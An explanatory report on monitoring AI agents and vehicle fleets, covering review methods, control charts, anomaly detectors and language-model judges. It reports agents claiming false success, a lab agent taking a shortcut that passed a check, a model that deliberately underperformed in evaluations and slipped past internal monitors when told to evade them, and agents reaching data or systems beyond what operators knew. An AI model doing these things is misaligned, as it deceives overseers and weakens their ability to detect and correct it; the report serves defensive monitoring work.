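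*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) advises companies to log at a useful level of detail instead of storing every reasoning step and tool call. This advice is hard to follow for novel failures because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. One compromise is to keep full trajectories for a few weeks, then only the actions, versions and outside changes.

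### Review during a run and afterwards

A check during a run can prevent harm that a later review could only discover. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a March 2026 case in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) observes that most logging tools collect data for later inspection and do not affect the run, so they would not have stopped the exposure.

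An advantage of reviewing a run afterwards is that the reviewer can see all of it and take time over it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent in a biology laboratory that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed the test. On another set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong result. Researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

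Reading every message in a run takes time. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents with two city names. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An operator with 1,000 such runs a day would need more than 60 people, each reading for eight hours a day.

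A person watching live has to understand the same material in less time. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing a few informative cues instead of a scrolling log. In another task at the same laboratory, the researcher looked at a plot of the positions of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong. But the lines still look plausible if the agent's labels are all off by one video frame.

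Automated checks can keep up with a run, but they use computing power on every one. Anthropic's checks for policy violations in model outputs once added 23% to the computing power required, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. The company reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if the light check adds 0.5% and sends 2% of traffic to a check that adds 23%, the total is 0.5 + 0.02 × 23, or about 1%. However, the heavier check never examines anything the light one misses, and a light check built around old kinds of failure may miss a new one.

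### Deciding which agents to watch live

An operator who cannot monitor everything closely has to choose where to do so. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) proposes three criteria for that choice: the stakes of the agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do.

| Criterion | Stronger case for live monitoring | Weaker case |
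|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles sensitive data, affects someone's health or safety, or can alter critical code | Summarises content or schedules meetings |
| Reversibility | Moves money, deletes data or sends messages | Works in a test environment |
| Affordances | Chooses and combines its own tools, and remembers earlier sessions | Follows a fixed workflow with set tools, and remembers only the current session |

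An agent can score high on one criterion and low on another. Scheduling meetings is a low-stakes task, for example, but the agent can't unsend the invitations. A wrong invitation is usually only embarrassing, so a review afterwards may be enough. Deleting customer records has high stakes, and recovery depends on a backup. For such cases, Partnership on AI recommends several layers of checks, including checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps.

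Operators should apply these criteria to everything the agent's permissions allow, not just its intended task, which may be much narrower. An agent that a company has classified as a harmless summariser may still have access to the customer database. In a survey for Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), 63% of the engineers who had deployed agents quickly said they had since discovered one using data or systems they did not know about. Monte Carlo sells monitoring products, so readers should treat the figure with some caution.

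### A trial of monitoring on an unfinished system

Someone has to sort the findings that monitors produce. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested a method for doing this on an agent system that checked company accounts for unrecorded liabilities. They used synthetic documents rather than a live deployment because they needed to know exactly where the errors were.

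The researchers created sets of ten documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of the companies, they made both a clean set and one with a single planted error, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates. The other 20 had only a clean set, which made 220 runs in total. The researchers knew of two faults in the system. It treated every document as an invoice, and the part that should have compared documents received none.

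Some monitors looked for odd results within one run, others compared a run with the rest, and one checked whether the system had processed every document it was supposed to. The researchers sorted findings by severity on a four-level scale adapted from a US military safety standard. A person reviews findings at the two most serious levels. Third-level findings get automated tracking and periodic sampling, and those at the lowest level get automatic handling or none.

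The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the triage rules sent 243 of them to people, a 43-fold reduction. Of those 243, 220 came from a quirk of the test setup. Hidden files created by a Mac had doubled the monitor's expected document count from 10 to 20, so it reported missing documents in every run. Excluding the quirk leaves 23 findings, and Boston and colleagues point out that the reduction is then even larger, at 445-fold. A reviewer would see the result less favourably, because nine out of ten cases they received would have been false alarms.

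The triage also failed to send the invoice fault to a person, although the fault affected every document that was not an invoice. The monitor that exposed it produced 10,057 findings, about 46 in each run, and the researchers had assigned all of them to the third level, which the trial's rules did not send for human review. The sensible response to thousands of identical findings is to group them and send one report to an engineer. That is possible here because the count hardly varied between runs, which suggests a constant fault.

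The paper's main claim is that structural faults like these hide errors in individual tasks. The monitors' findings for runs with a planted error were indistinguishable from those for clean runs. If the system misreads every purchase order as an invoice, the monitor flags correct and incorrect orders alike. The claim is convincing for faults that affect every run in the same way. Boston and colleagues expect a narrower fault, such as one that appears only with long documents, to hide errors only in those documents. They tested one system. They also predict that monitors would start to detect task errors after engineers repaired the structural faults, but this remains untested.

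### Finding patterns nobody searched for

Those monitors all checked properties that somebody had chosen beforehand. Clustering instead groups similar runs without a list of faults to look for. In the privacy-preserving form, a language model first summarises each conversation or run, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close. A model gives each group a title. The system hides groups with too few users, since a small group might identify someone.

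Staff can then read the titles and sizes of the groups without reading anybody's conversations. A group titled "agent reports tests as passed without running them" would be worth investigating even if no one had thought to search for it. Anthropic introduced such a system, Clio, in 2024 and used the same approach to study how much autonomy people give its agents.

Clustering is better at finding common failures than rare ones. A failure that has affected three people may fall below the minimum group size. The summary can also leave out the important detail. If it describes only the user's request, the run that deleted 40 customer records will be grouped with thousands of ordinary database tasks.

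### Written reasoning as a signal

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This can help an investigator distinguish failures that look the same from outside. The agent that deleted the customer records might have written that the names proved they were duplicates, or it might have noted that the addresses differed and deleted them anyway. The first would suggest a bad matching rule, and the second a tendency to ignore contrary evidence. Reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, which gives a live monitor more time to respond.

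An agent's written explanation may not accurately describe what produced its action. Passi and Singh call such explanations unstable evidence, particularly when someone asks an agent to explain itself after the run. A 2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, Gizmodo reported.

A model's written reasoning became a weaker signal of misbehavior with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that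 the model was hiding coded messages in ordinary text.

The system card, a document published with the model, calls the change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, there could be fewer flags partly because misbehaviour had become harder to see.

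Fortune (2026) reported that several safety researchers were more worried about the precedent. Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can repeat internal computation without writing anything down, and they feared that other companies would extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Incriminating reasoning is still good grounds for an operator to stop a run, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the run is safe, so operators have to rely more on the log of actions and outside changes.

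### What reviewers never see

An action log can miss an action's consequences. For example, it may record that an agent changed a price and the database accepted the change, but not that another program then emailed the new price to every customer. Huo and colleagues list such side effects among the hardest things to check in testing. Operators can catch some of them by comparing the agent's log with the records of the systems it touched.

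Sometimes the log itself is inadequate. A second report from Partnership on AI, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, finds that the software frameworks companies use to build agents do not consistently generate the records needed to monitor those agents. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a hosting platform that keeps only a rolling window of recent logs, has no searchable history and sends no alerts for unexpected behaviour. If the operator takes longer to recognise a failure than the platform keeps its logs, the logs of the first occurrence will be gone.

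Sampling leaves another gap. If reviewers read a random 1% of runs, a failure that monitors miss has to occur about 69 times before the sample has an even chance of including it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention network monitoring systems that log one data packet in 1,000, and at that rate the failure would have to occur about 690 times. Reading more of the high-stakes runs helps, provided the operator has identified them correctly.

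Customers often notice failures first. In Monte Carlo's survey, 52% of the engineers said they discovered problems through customer complaints, and only 47% said they could easily trace a failure through the whole system. A complaint usually reaches customer service with a name and a date but nothing that links it to a particular run. People who are not customers may not know that an agent was involved. If the agent's messages and transactions carry a reference number for the run, staff can match a complaint to its trajectory, and reviewers can examine a failure that both the monitor and the sample missed.

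## Detecting a rise in the rate of failures

An operator with thousands of runs a week will see some failures every week, and the number will vary even if nothing has changed. Suppose a fleet of cars has averaged two unplanned stops in traffic a week, and this week there were five. At a steady rate of two, chance alone produces a week with five or more about once every 19 weeks. An operator who investigates every such week will waste most of that work, but one who ignores them all could let a real doubling of the rate continue for months.

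### Control limits

The simplest rule sets a limit on the weekly count. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, its variance equals its mean, so a mean of λ gives a standard deviation of √λ. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the usual control limits as λ ± 3√λ. For a mean of two, the upper limit is 2 + 3 × 1.41, or about 6.2, so a week with seven or more events triggers an alarm. The lower limit would be negative, so it doesn't apply.

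If the rate stayed at two failures a week, 0.45% of weeks would reach seven by chance, causing a false alarm about once every four years. If the rate doubled to four a week, only 11% of weeks would reach seven, and the operator would wait nine weeks on average for an alarm. The rule is slow because it uses only one week's count at a time. Three consecutive weeks with five, six and five failures would not trigger it, although such a run would be very unlikely at the old rate.

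### The cumulative sum

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines the evidence from successive weeks. Each week the operator adds the new count x(t) to a running total S, subtracts a fixed amount k, and replaces any negative result with zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. The value of k depends on the baseline rate, λ0, and the higher rate that the operator wants to detect, λ1:

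k = (λ1 − λ0) / ln(λ1/λ0)

The value k always falls between the baseline rate and the higher rate. At the baseline rate, the weekly count is usually below k, so S keeps returning to zero, while at the higher rate S tends to climb.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a negative total would show only that recent data looked normal. Without the reset to zero, a year with few failures would build up a large negative total, which a new failure would have to cancel before the chart could raise an alarm.

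As an illustration, take λ0 = 2 and λ1 = 4 events a week. Then k = 2 / ln 2, or about 2.89. With h = 5, five weeks might go like this:

| Week | Count | Count minus k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.89 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.11 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.11 | 6.44 (alarm) |

No single week reached seven, so the simpler rule would have missed this rise. The chart also gives a rough idea of when the rise began. S was last at zero in week one, so engineers might first check what changed around week two.

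### Choosing the alarm limit

A higher h means fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a real rise. The table below shows this trade-off for the same two rates. The CUSUM rows use k rounded to 3 to keep the totals in whole numbers. With that value, the alarm in the example above would still come in week five.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
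|---|---|---|
| Seven or more events in one week | 220 weeks | 9 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 85 weeks | 4 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 410 weeks | 6 weeks |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 4,100 weeks | 9 weeks |

With a threshold of h = 8, the CUSUM chart detects a doubling of the failure rate about as quickly as the single-week limit does, with nearly 19 times fewer false alarms. Raising h by one delays detection by about a week but roughly doubles the time between false alarms.

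People often choose a tolerable rate of false alarms and calculate h from it. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes a trial chart of weekly reports from field veterinarians, with k and h set to give one expected false alarm every 52 weeks. An operator might accept more false alarms than that for a failure that could kill someone, and far fewer for one that only annoys customers.

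### Wald's test and the problem of repeated looks

The formula for k comes from a test that Abraham Wald published during the Second World War. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, addressed how to test a hypothesis as data arrive, without fixing the sample size beforehand. After each week, the operator calculates how many times more probable the counts so far would be at the higher rate than at the baseline rate. For Poisson counts, the logarithm of this ratio changes each week by

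x ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)

Dividing by ln(λ1/λ0) gives x − k, the amount that a CUSUM chart adds. So k is the weekly count that favours neither rate.

The operator stops the test when the ratio is high enough to conclude that the rate has risen or low enough to conclude that it hasn't. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of each kind of error, these limits are about 19 and 1/19. In the example, the ratio is 5.5 after week four and 48 after week five, so this test would also stop in week five.

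Wald's test suits a question with a definite start, such as whether a new release fails at twice the old rate, while a CUSUM chart is better for continuous monitoring, where a rise could begin at any time. Wald's test can take a very long time if the true rate lies between the two hypotheses, for example at three events a week. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be why the test never became common in clinical trials.

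An ordinary significance test assumes that someone looks at the result once, after collecting a planned amount of data. An operator with a live dashboard looks much more often and acts the first time the result seems significant. Each look at the accumulating data adds another opportunity for a false alarm. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated the chance of at least one false alarm when each test has a nominal 5% false alarm rate. The chance is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten, and 32% with 50, which is roughly a year of weekly checks.

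*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found a similar result in simulated survey experiments. When conventional tests were run continuously as responses arrived, they had reported a non-existent effect in about 35% of cases by the 2,500th respondent. If this monitoring never ends, a false alarm eventually becomes certain.

Pocock's remedy was to make each test stricter. With ten planned looks at the data, requiring significance at about the 1% level each time keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. This works for a clinical trial with a fixed schedule, but monitoring a fleet has no planned end.

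Later methods remove the need for a schedule. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) extended Wald's ratio to online experiments that compare two versions of a product. The method averages the ratio over many possible effect sizes, so the tester doesn't have to choose one λ1. If there is no real difference, the expected value of this average stays at 1 however long the test runs, and the chance that the average ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the average at any time and stop when it reaches 20. All three researchers had ties to Optimizely, which sells software for such experiments, but the guarantee is mathematical. The method would suit an operator who runs an old and a new release side by side and wants to stop the new one as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

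### Events too rare to chart

These charts work poorly for the failures that matter most. The normal approximation behind standard limits works best when the expected count is at least four to six, according to Quality Digest. At Waymo's June 2026 rate of one serious-injury crash about every five months, the expected weekly count is 0.046. The standard formula then sets the upper limit at 0.69, so every crash would trigger an alarm.

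Operators can chart the time or miles between events instead. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) did this with escalators, using how long each one ran before a fault and how long the repair took. The CUSUM chart gave a clear alarm by the 16th observation, while a chart that tested each observation separately never did. But changing the chart can't make up for a lack of events, and Waymo's fleet would take more than six years to have 16 serious-injury crashes at the June rate.

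The usual alternative is to count precursors, which are more frequent events that operators expect to rise and fall with the harm. For cars, these include near misses, hard braking and interventions by a safety driver. For agents, they include retries, failed tool calls and corrections by users. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) records retries, delays and tool success at every step, and applies CUSUM within individual runs.

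The number of precursors depends heavily on how they are defined. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios based on driver homogenous* reports that researchers later extracted 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes from the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary driving around Washington, DC. That is about 11 near-crashes per crash. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 2,272 near-crashes and 1,465 crashes in a larger study, SHRP 2, which is fewer than two per crash. SHRP 2 counted any contact with an object as a crash, and even a single tyre leaving the road, which probably explains much of the difference. An operator who changes the threshold for "hard braking" has to recalculate the baseline, or the chart will show a change even when driving has stayed the same.

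### Does the precursor predict harm?

Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, cite two conditions for using a precursor in place of crashes: the precursor and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. To check the second condition, the researchers compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. After they adjusted for traffic, road type, ramps and the number of lanes, road segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and the relationship was statistically significant.

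The association between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California, with coefficients of 0.23 and 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, twice as much hard braking corresponds to about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. A statistically significant precursor can therefore be of little use for predicting how much harm to expect.

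The study also compared places, whereas an operator needs to compare periods or software releases. A busy motorway junction has more hard braking and more crashes, but that doesn't mean a release that brakes hard more often will crash more. It may be braking for pedestrians that the previous release noticed too late. A car that fails to see a pedestrian at all won't brake, so the most dangerous failures may not show up in this measure.

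A better test is whether changes in how often the precursor occurred under past releases predicted later changes in harm, using only releases that played no part in choosing the precursor. Investigators can also check whether the precursor became more common before known crashes. Intervention counts need particular care, because a supervisor who pays less attention will intervene less often, which will look like an improvement.

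This test is easier with agents because people can grade a sample of finished tasks. Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs, of which 500 involved repeated retries, and graders find serious errors in 8% of the runs with repeated retries and 2% of the others. Repeated retries indicate higher risk, but at these rates the 500 runs contain 40 errors and the other 9,500 contain 190, so 83% of the errors occurred in runs without repeated retries. A chart of retries would help detect one group of failures but almost none of the rest.

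### Many charts and short baselines

An operator who tracks ten kinds of event in five cities has 50 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm every 410 weeks on average, the operator will get one about every eight weeks. Raising h from 5 to 8 in the earlier example would reduce this to about one every year and a half, but detecting a doubling would take three more weeks. Combining the cities would reduce the 50 charts to ten, but a failure confined to one city would be harder to see.

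A short baseline can cause more false alarms than the design suggests, because it gives an imprecise estimate of the normal rate. If 20 events occur in ten weeks, the average is two a week, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9, which is the value of k in the worked example. At that rate, S no longer tends to return to zero, and false alarms will come every few months instead of every few years.

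Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, simulated charts whose limits were calculated from an estimated baseline as though it were exact. Between 40% and 60% of these charts gave false alarms more often than intended. An earlier recommendation was to collect at least 200 periods of baseline data. With weekly counts, that would take nearly four years, which is too long for an agent whose model changes every few months.

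Their solution is to set h as if the baseline rate were at the upper end of its plausible range. They tested it on past reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries. The adjusted charts raised ten alarms, nine of which matched major outbreaks. The unadjusted charts raised 26 alarms, 14 real and 12 false. The adjustment removed 11 false alarms but also five real ones. Disease agencies may prefer the adjusted charts because a false travel warning is harmful, but an operator who can check an alarm in an hour might reasonably prefer the unadjusted ones.

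### Growth and changes in the work

If a fleet doubles its mileage, its weekly count of failures will double even if each car drives as well as before. For a rate of λ per million miles and n million miles driven, the control limits are λ ± 3√(λ/n). A fleet with 0.5 events per million miles has an upper limit of 1.56 per million at four million miles a week, and 1.25 at eight million. In a CUSUM chart of weekly counts, k has to double with the mileage, from 2.89 to 5.77 in the example, and the operator should recalculate h as well. Leaving the chart unchanged would produce false alarms as the fleet grew and hide a real problem if it shrank, since half the mileage at twice the failure rate gives the same count.

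Heidema and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own data, where more infected travellers could mean more disease or more travel. Seasons can also make a chart misleading. If ice makes hard braking more common, a constant baseline will tend to trigger alarms every winter, and it may miss a smaller problem in summer.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also raise the number of failures. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. In a week with 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, the expected number of failures is 14. If users then give it 600 easy tasks and 400 hard ones, the expected number rises to 26, with no change in the agent. Hospitals have the same difficulty when they monitor surgeons, because some surgeons take sicker patients. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* describes a CUSUM chart that compares each patient's outcome with their estimated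 risk of death. An agent's operator could estimate each task's risk of failure and make the same comparison.

The estimate should use only information available before the run started. If a faulty update makes the agent take more steps, and the operator adjusts for the number of steps in a run, the extra failures will look normal for longer tasks.

Events may also come in clusters, contrary to the Poisson assumption. One power cut can stop hundreds of cars in an evening. Li and colleagues found more variation in crash counts than the Poisson distribution allows, and used a model that accounts for the extra variation. If the variance were three times the mean, the upper limit for an average of two events would be 9.3 instead of 6.2. An operator can check for clustering by comparing the variance of past weekly counts with their mean. The operator can also count a power cut as one event, provided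 someone records how many cars it stopped.

### Failures that nobody counts

All these methods start with a category of event and a way to recognise it. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA, so someone was already counting those events. A new kind of failure may have no category. For example, if an agent begins to invent manager approvals, the rate of failed tool calls will not rise.

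Counts of broad categories, such as all customer complaints or all interventions, help a little because a failure that nobody has named can raise them. But for a fleet that gets 400 complaints a week, the standard limit is 460, so a new failure that adds ten a week is likely to go unnoticed. Narrower categories make such a rise easier to see, but only after someone has recognised the failure and started to count it.

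## Detecting an abnormal run while it is under way

Rate charts need a named category of failure and many runs. An operator who wants to stop one bad run before it finishes has only the run so far and a record of earlier ones. If the failure is new, nothing in that record resembles it. One solution is to train a detector only on normal runs and raise an alarm when a run departs from them. Statisticians call this a one-class detector because it needs no examples of failure.

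### Measuring distance from normal

The detector first converts each step of a run into a list of numbers, called features. Dubey used 43 features in the basic version of one detector. Thirty-two summarise the text, four measure how low a probability the model assigned to the words it generated, and the rest record the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and any error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) instead uses the model's activations, the internal values it computes before it acts. Operators who rent a model from another company usually can't see its activations, so they depend on features like Dubey's.

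The detector then scores how far these features lie from those of normal runs. A standard score is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of features, μ is their average over normal runs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to features that normally vary a lot and more weight to combinations of values that rarely occur.

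Suppose an agent's normal runs average 20 steps and 10 tool calls, with standard deviations of 5 and 3, and longer runs nearly always have more calls (a correlation of 0.9). One new run has 30 steps and 16 calls, and another has 30 steps and 4 calls. Both are two standard deviations from the average on each feature, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 and the second 8.9, because long runs with few tool calls are very rare.

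The matrix has an entry for every pair of features. In their main test, Naagarajan and Streif measured 4,096 activations at one point in the model, which gives about 8.4 million entries, far too many to estimate from a few dozen runs. They therefore ignored the correlations, divided each activation's deviation by its standard deviation, and combined the results into one distance per step. A run's score is the largest of these distances.

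A failure can also develop through steps that each look ordinary. Dubey's main detector predicts the features of each step from the steps before it and adds up the prediction errors with a cumulative sum (CUSUM).

### Setting the alarm threshold

The operator sets the threshold using normal runs that were not used to fit the detector, because a detector tends to give lower scores to the runs it learned from. The threshold should apply to the highest score in a run. If each normal step had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a normal run of 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Dubey takes the highest score from each held-out normal run and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs exceed it.

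A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number between 0 and 1. With n held-out normal runs, the p-value of a new run is

p = (1 + number of held-out runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 held-out runs score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. An operator who raises an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less will get false alarms on at most 1% of normal runs, on average. This guarantee works with any scoring method, but it assumes that the held-out runs and the new normal run are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, so the new run is no more likely than any other to have the highest score.

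The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every run a random score would also satisfy it, but would catch only 1% of failures.

The number of held-out runs, n, also limits how strict the threshold can be, since p cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). Naagarajan and Streif's main test had only 64 successful runs. Even with all 64 held out, the lowest possible p would be about 0.015, so an operator who required p to be 0.01 or less would never get an alarm.

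Exchangeability can fail when the operator changes the model. Dubey fitted a detector to healthy runs of one small language model, then applied it to another model doing the same tasks with the same tools. The detector raised alarms in 75% of the second model's healthy runs, and its scores separated failed runs from healthy ones about as well as guessing. It worked again after Dubey refitted it to healthy runs of the second model.

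An operator needs fresh normal runs after each major change, but at that point nobody has checked which runs are normal. Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector remained useful when about 30% of its supposedly normal runs were failures. That is encouraging, though less so if a new version makes the same mistake in many of its early runs.

### Unfamiliar runs and wrong ones

A high score means only that a run is unfamiliar. If a driverless car meets a funeral procession for the first time and waits for it to pass, its sensor data will look unlike anything in the record, even though the car has done the right thing. A car can also fail in a familiar situation, as Waymo's cars did when they drove past stopped school buses.

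An unusual agent run isn't necessarily a failed one. A customer may write in a language that no earlier customer used and still get a correct answer. A failed run can also look normal. An agent that merges the records of two different people with the same name may make the same calls, in the same order, as one that merges true duplicates, so a detector that checks only the sequence of calls can't distinguish them.

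Scoring the input and the agent's actions separately helps in choosing a response. If only the input is unfamiliar, the agent might continue with tighter limits or ask for help. Stopping the run is easier to justify when the actions are strange even though the input is routine.

A run that completes its task can still be abnormal if it goes wrong along the way. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,264 runs in which agents worked on standard tool-use tasks. Of the 31,135 runs that passed the task's own check, 9.33% had a fault in the process, such as the agent ignoring an error or writing to an outside system before resolving an ambiguity. The researchers' labels differed from human annotators' labels on 20 of 300 sampled runs, or 6.7%, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower.

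### How well the detectors work on agents

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUROC covers every threshold, a detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still detect almost no failures at the threshold in use.

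Dubey's study covers 2,823 runs, some with simulated data and others with live agents and real tools. Dubey inserted most of the failures. Detection rates on nine sets of live runs varied greatly with the type of failure.

| Inserted failure | Share detected, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors lead to more tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Agent abandons its goal abruptly | 66% to 86% on four of the five sets that included it |
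| Tool returns garbled data | 5% to 50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The detector did best on failures that change what the agent does. When the agent does its usual work with bad data, there is little abnormal behavior to detect.

The detector can also miss failures that begin near the end of a run. On 1,882 runs from another research group, it had an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. In 61% of the failed runs, no more than three steps remained after the failure began, so the accumulated errors had little time to reach the threshold.

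Naagarajan and Streif tested detectors on τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The final state of the database determines whether the agent succeeded. They compared their distance score with much simpler signals.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated cycles of steps | 0.670 |
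| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |

The advantage is statistically significant over transcript length and text distance, but less certain over counting steps, where the 95% intervals overlap. Long runs failed more often on airline tasks but slightly less often on shop tasks, so an operator who relied on length would need a different rule for each type of task.

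Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early or handed the task to a person. Only 66 of the 596 failed runs contained a step that demonstrably put the goal out of reach. A run with an omission looks almost normal, because the agent makes ordinary calls, writes ordinary text and then stops. On 73 failed runs without tool errors, drawn from this set and a related one, the AUROC of Naagarajan and Streif's score fell to 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720).

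The agent in the main test succeeded in 64 of 660 runs. Few operators would deploy an agent that fails 90% of the time, and a better agent's failures may look quite different.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turned runs into a map in which each state is a kind of step, such as a search or an edit, and recorded how often each state led to the next. The maps for 12 public datasets needed between 7 and 43 states. Checking only whether a run followed known transitions predicted failure no better than chance. Failed runs took the same paths as successful ones, but with different frequencies.

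Adding those frequencies, along with errors and message lengths at each state, raised the AUROC to as much as 0.941. The researchers got this result by training a classifier on runs they already knew had succeeded or failed, so the figure measures how well it recognizes familiar kinds of failure.

Cho and colleagues also tested a simple rule that monitored SWE-agent, a coding agent, during each run and raised an alarm if the agent kept repeating itself. On average, the alarm came 32% of the way through a run. The rule caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of runs failed, so flagging every run would have been correct almost as often. These figures imply that the rule also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run would have scored slightly higher on F1 (0.914 against 0.904), a measure that combines the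 share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

### Asking a language model to judge the run

Many operators give the transcript to a second language model and ask whether the agent succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif tried this with a model from Mistral, which called 99% of the runs failures. Even when they ranked the runs by the model's confidence, the AUROC was only 0.433.

They also cite a broader result from Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), that language-model judges of false success never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A false success is a run in which the agent claims to have finished the task but has not. For example, an airline agent may report a $686 refund that is not in the database. Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight families of models and classified 616 of the 1,730 failures as false successes.

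Advani then gave five judges a sample of 295 runs, using five prompts. One prompt listed criteria to check, and another told the judge to go through the run turn by turn. The best result, an AUROC of 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Advani also gave three of the judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, and their best AUROC was 0.632.

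Advani argues that confident language misleads the judges. When a false success was paired with a run in which the agent admitted failure, the judges rated the honest run as more likely to have failed 70% to 82% of the time, although both had failed. This supports Advani's explanation well. Advani also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, but that score shows little about how well they detect failure. Every run in that sample had failed, so a perfect judge would have given them all the same verdict and scored 0.5.

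A much simpler program did better than the judges on τ²-bench. It learned which words and phrases distinguish false successes from true ones, and reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If reviewers read the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking. However, the program needs labelled examples, so it would be a poor choice for a failure that nobody has labelled. Its AUROC also fell to 0.69 or lower when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the other way round.

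The five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. How many failures a judge misses also depends on the kind of failure. In Dubey's test, a Gemini judge detected all 21 runs in which the agent abandoned its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted data. Dubey's own detector caught all of the corrupted runs in the same set, so each method could catch failures that the other misses.

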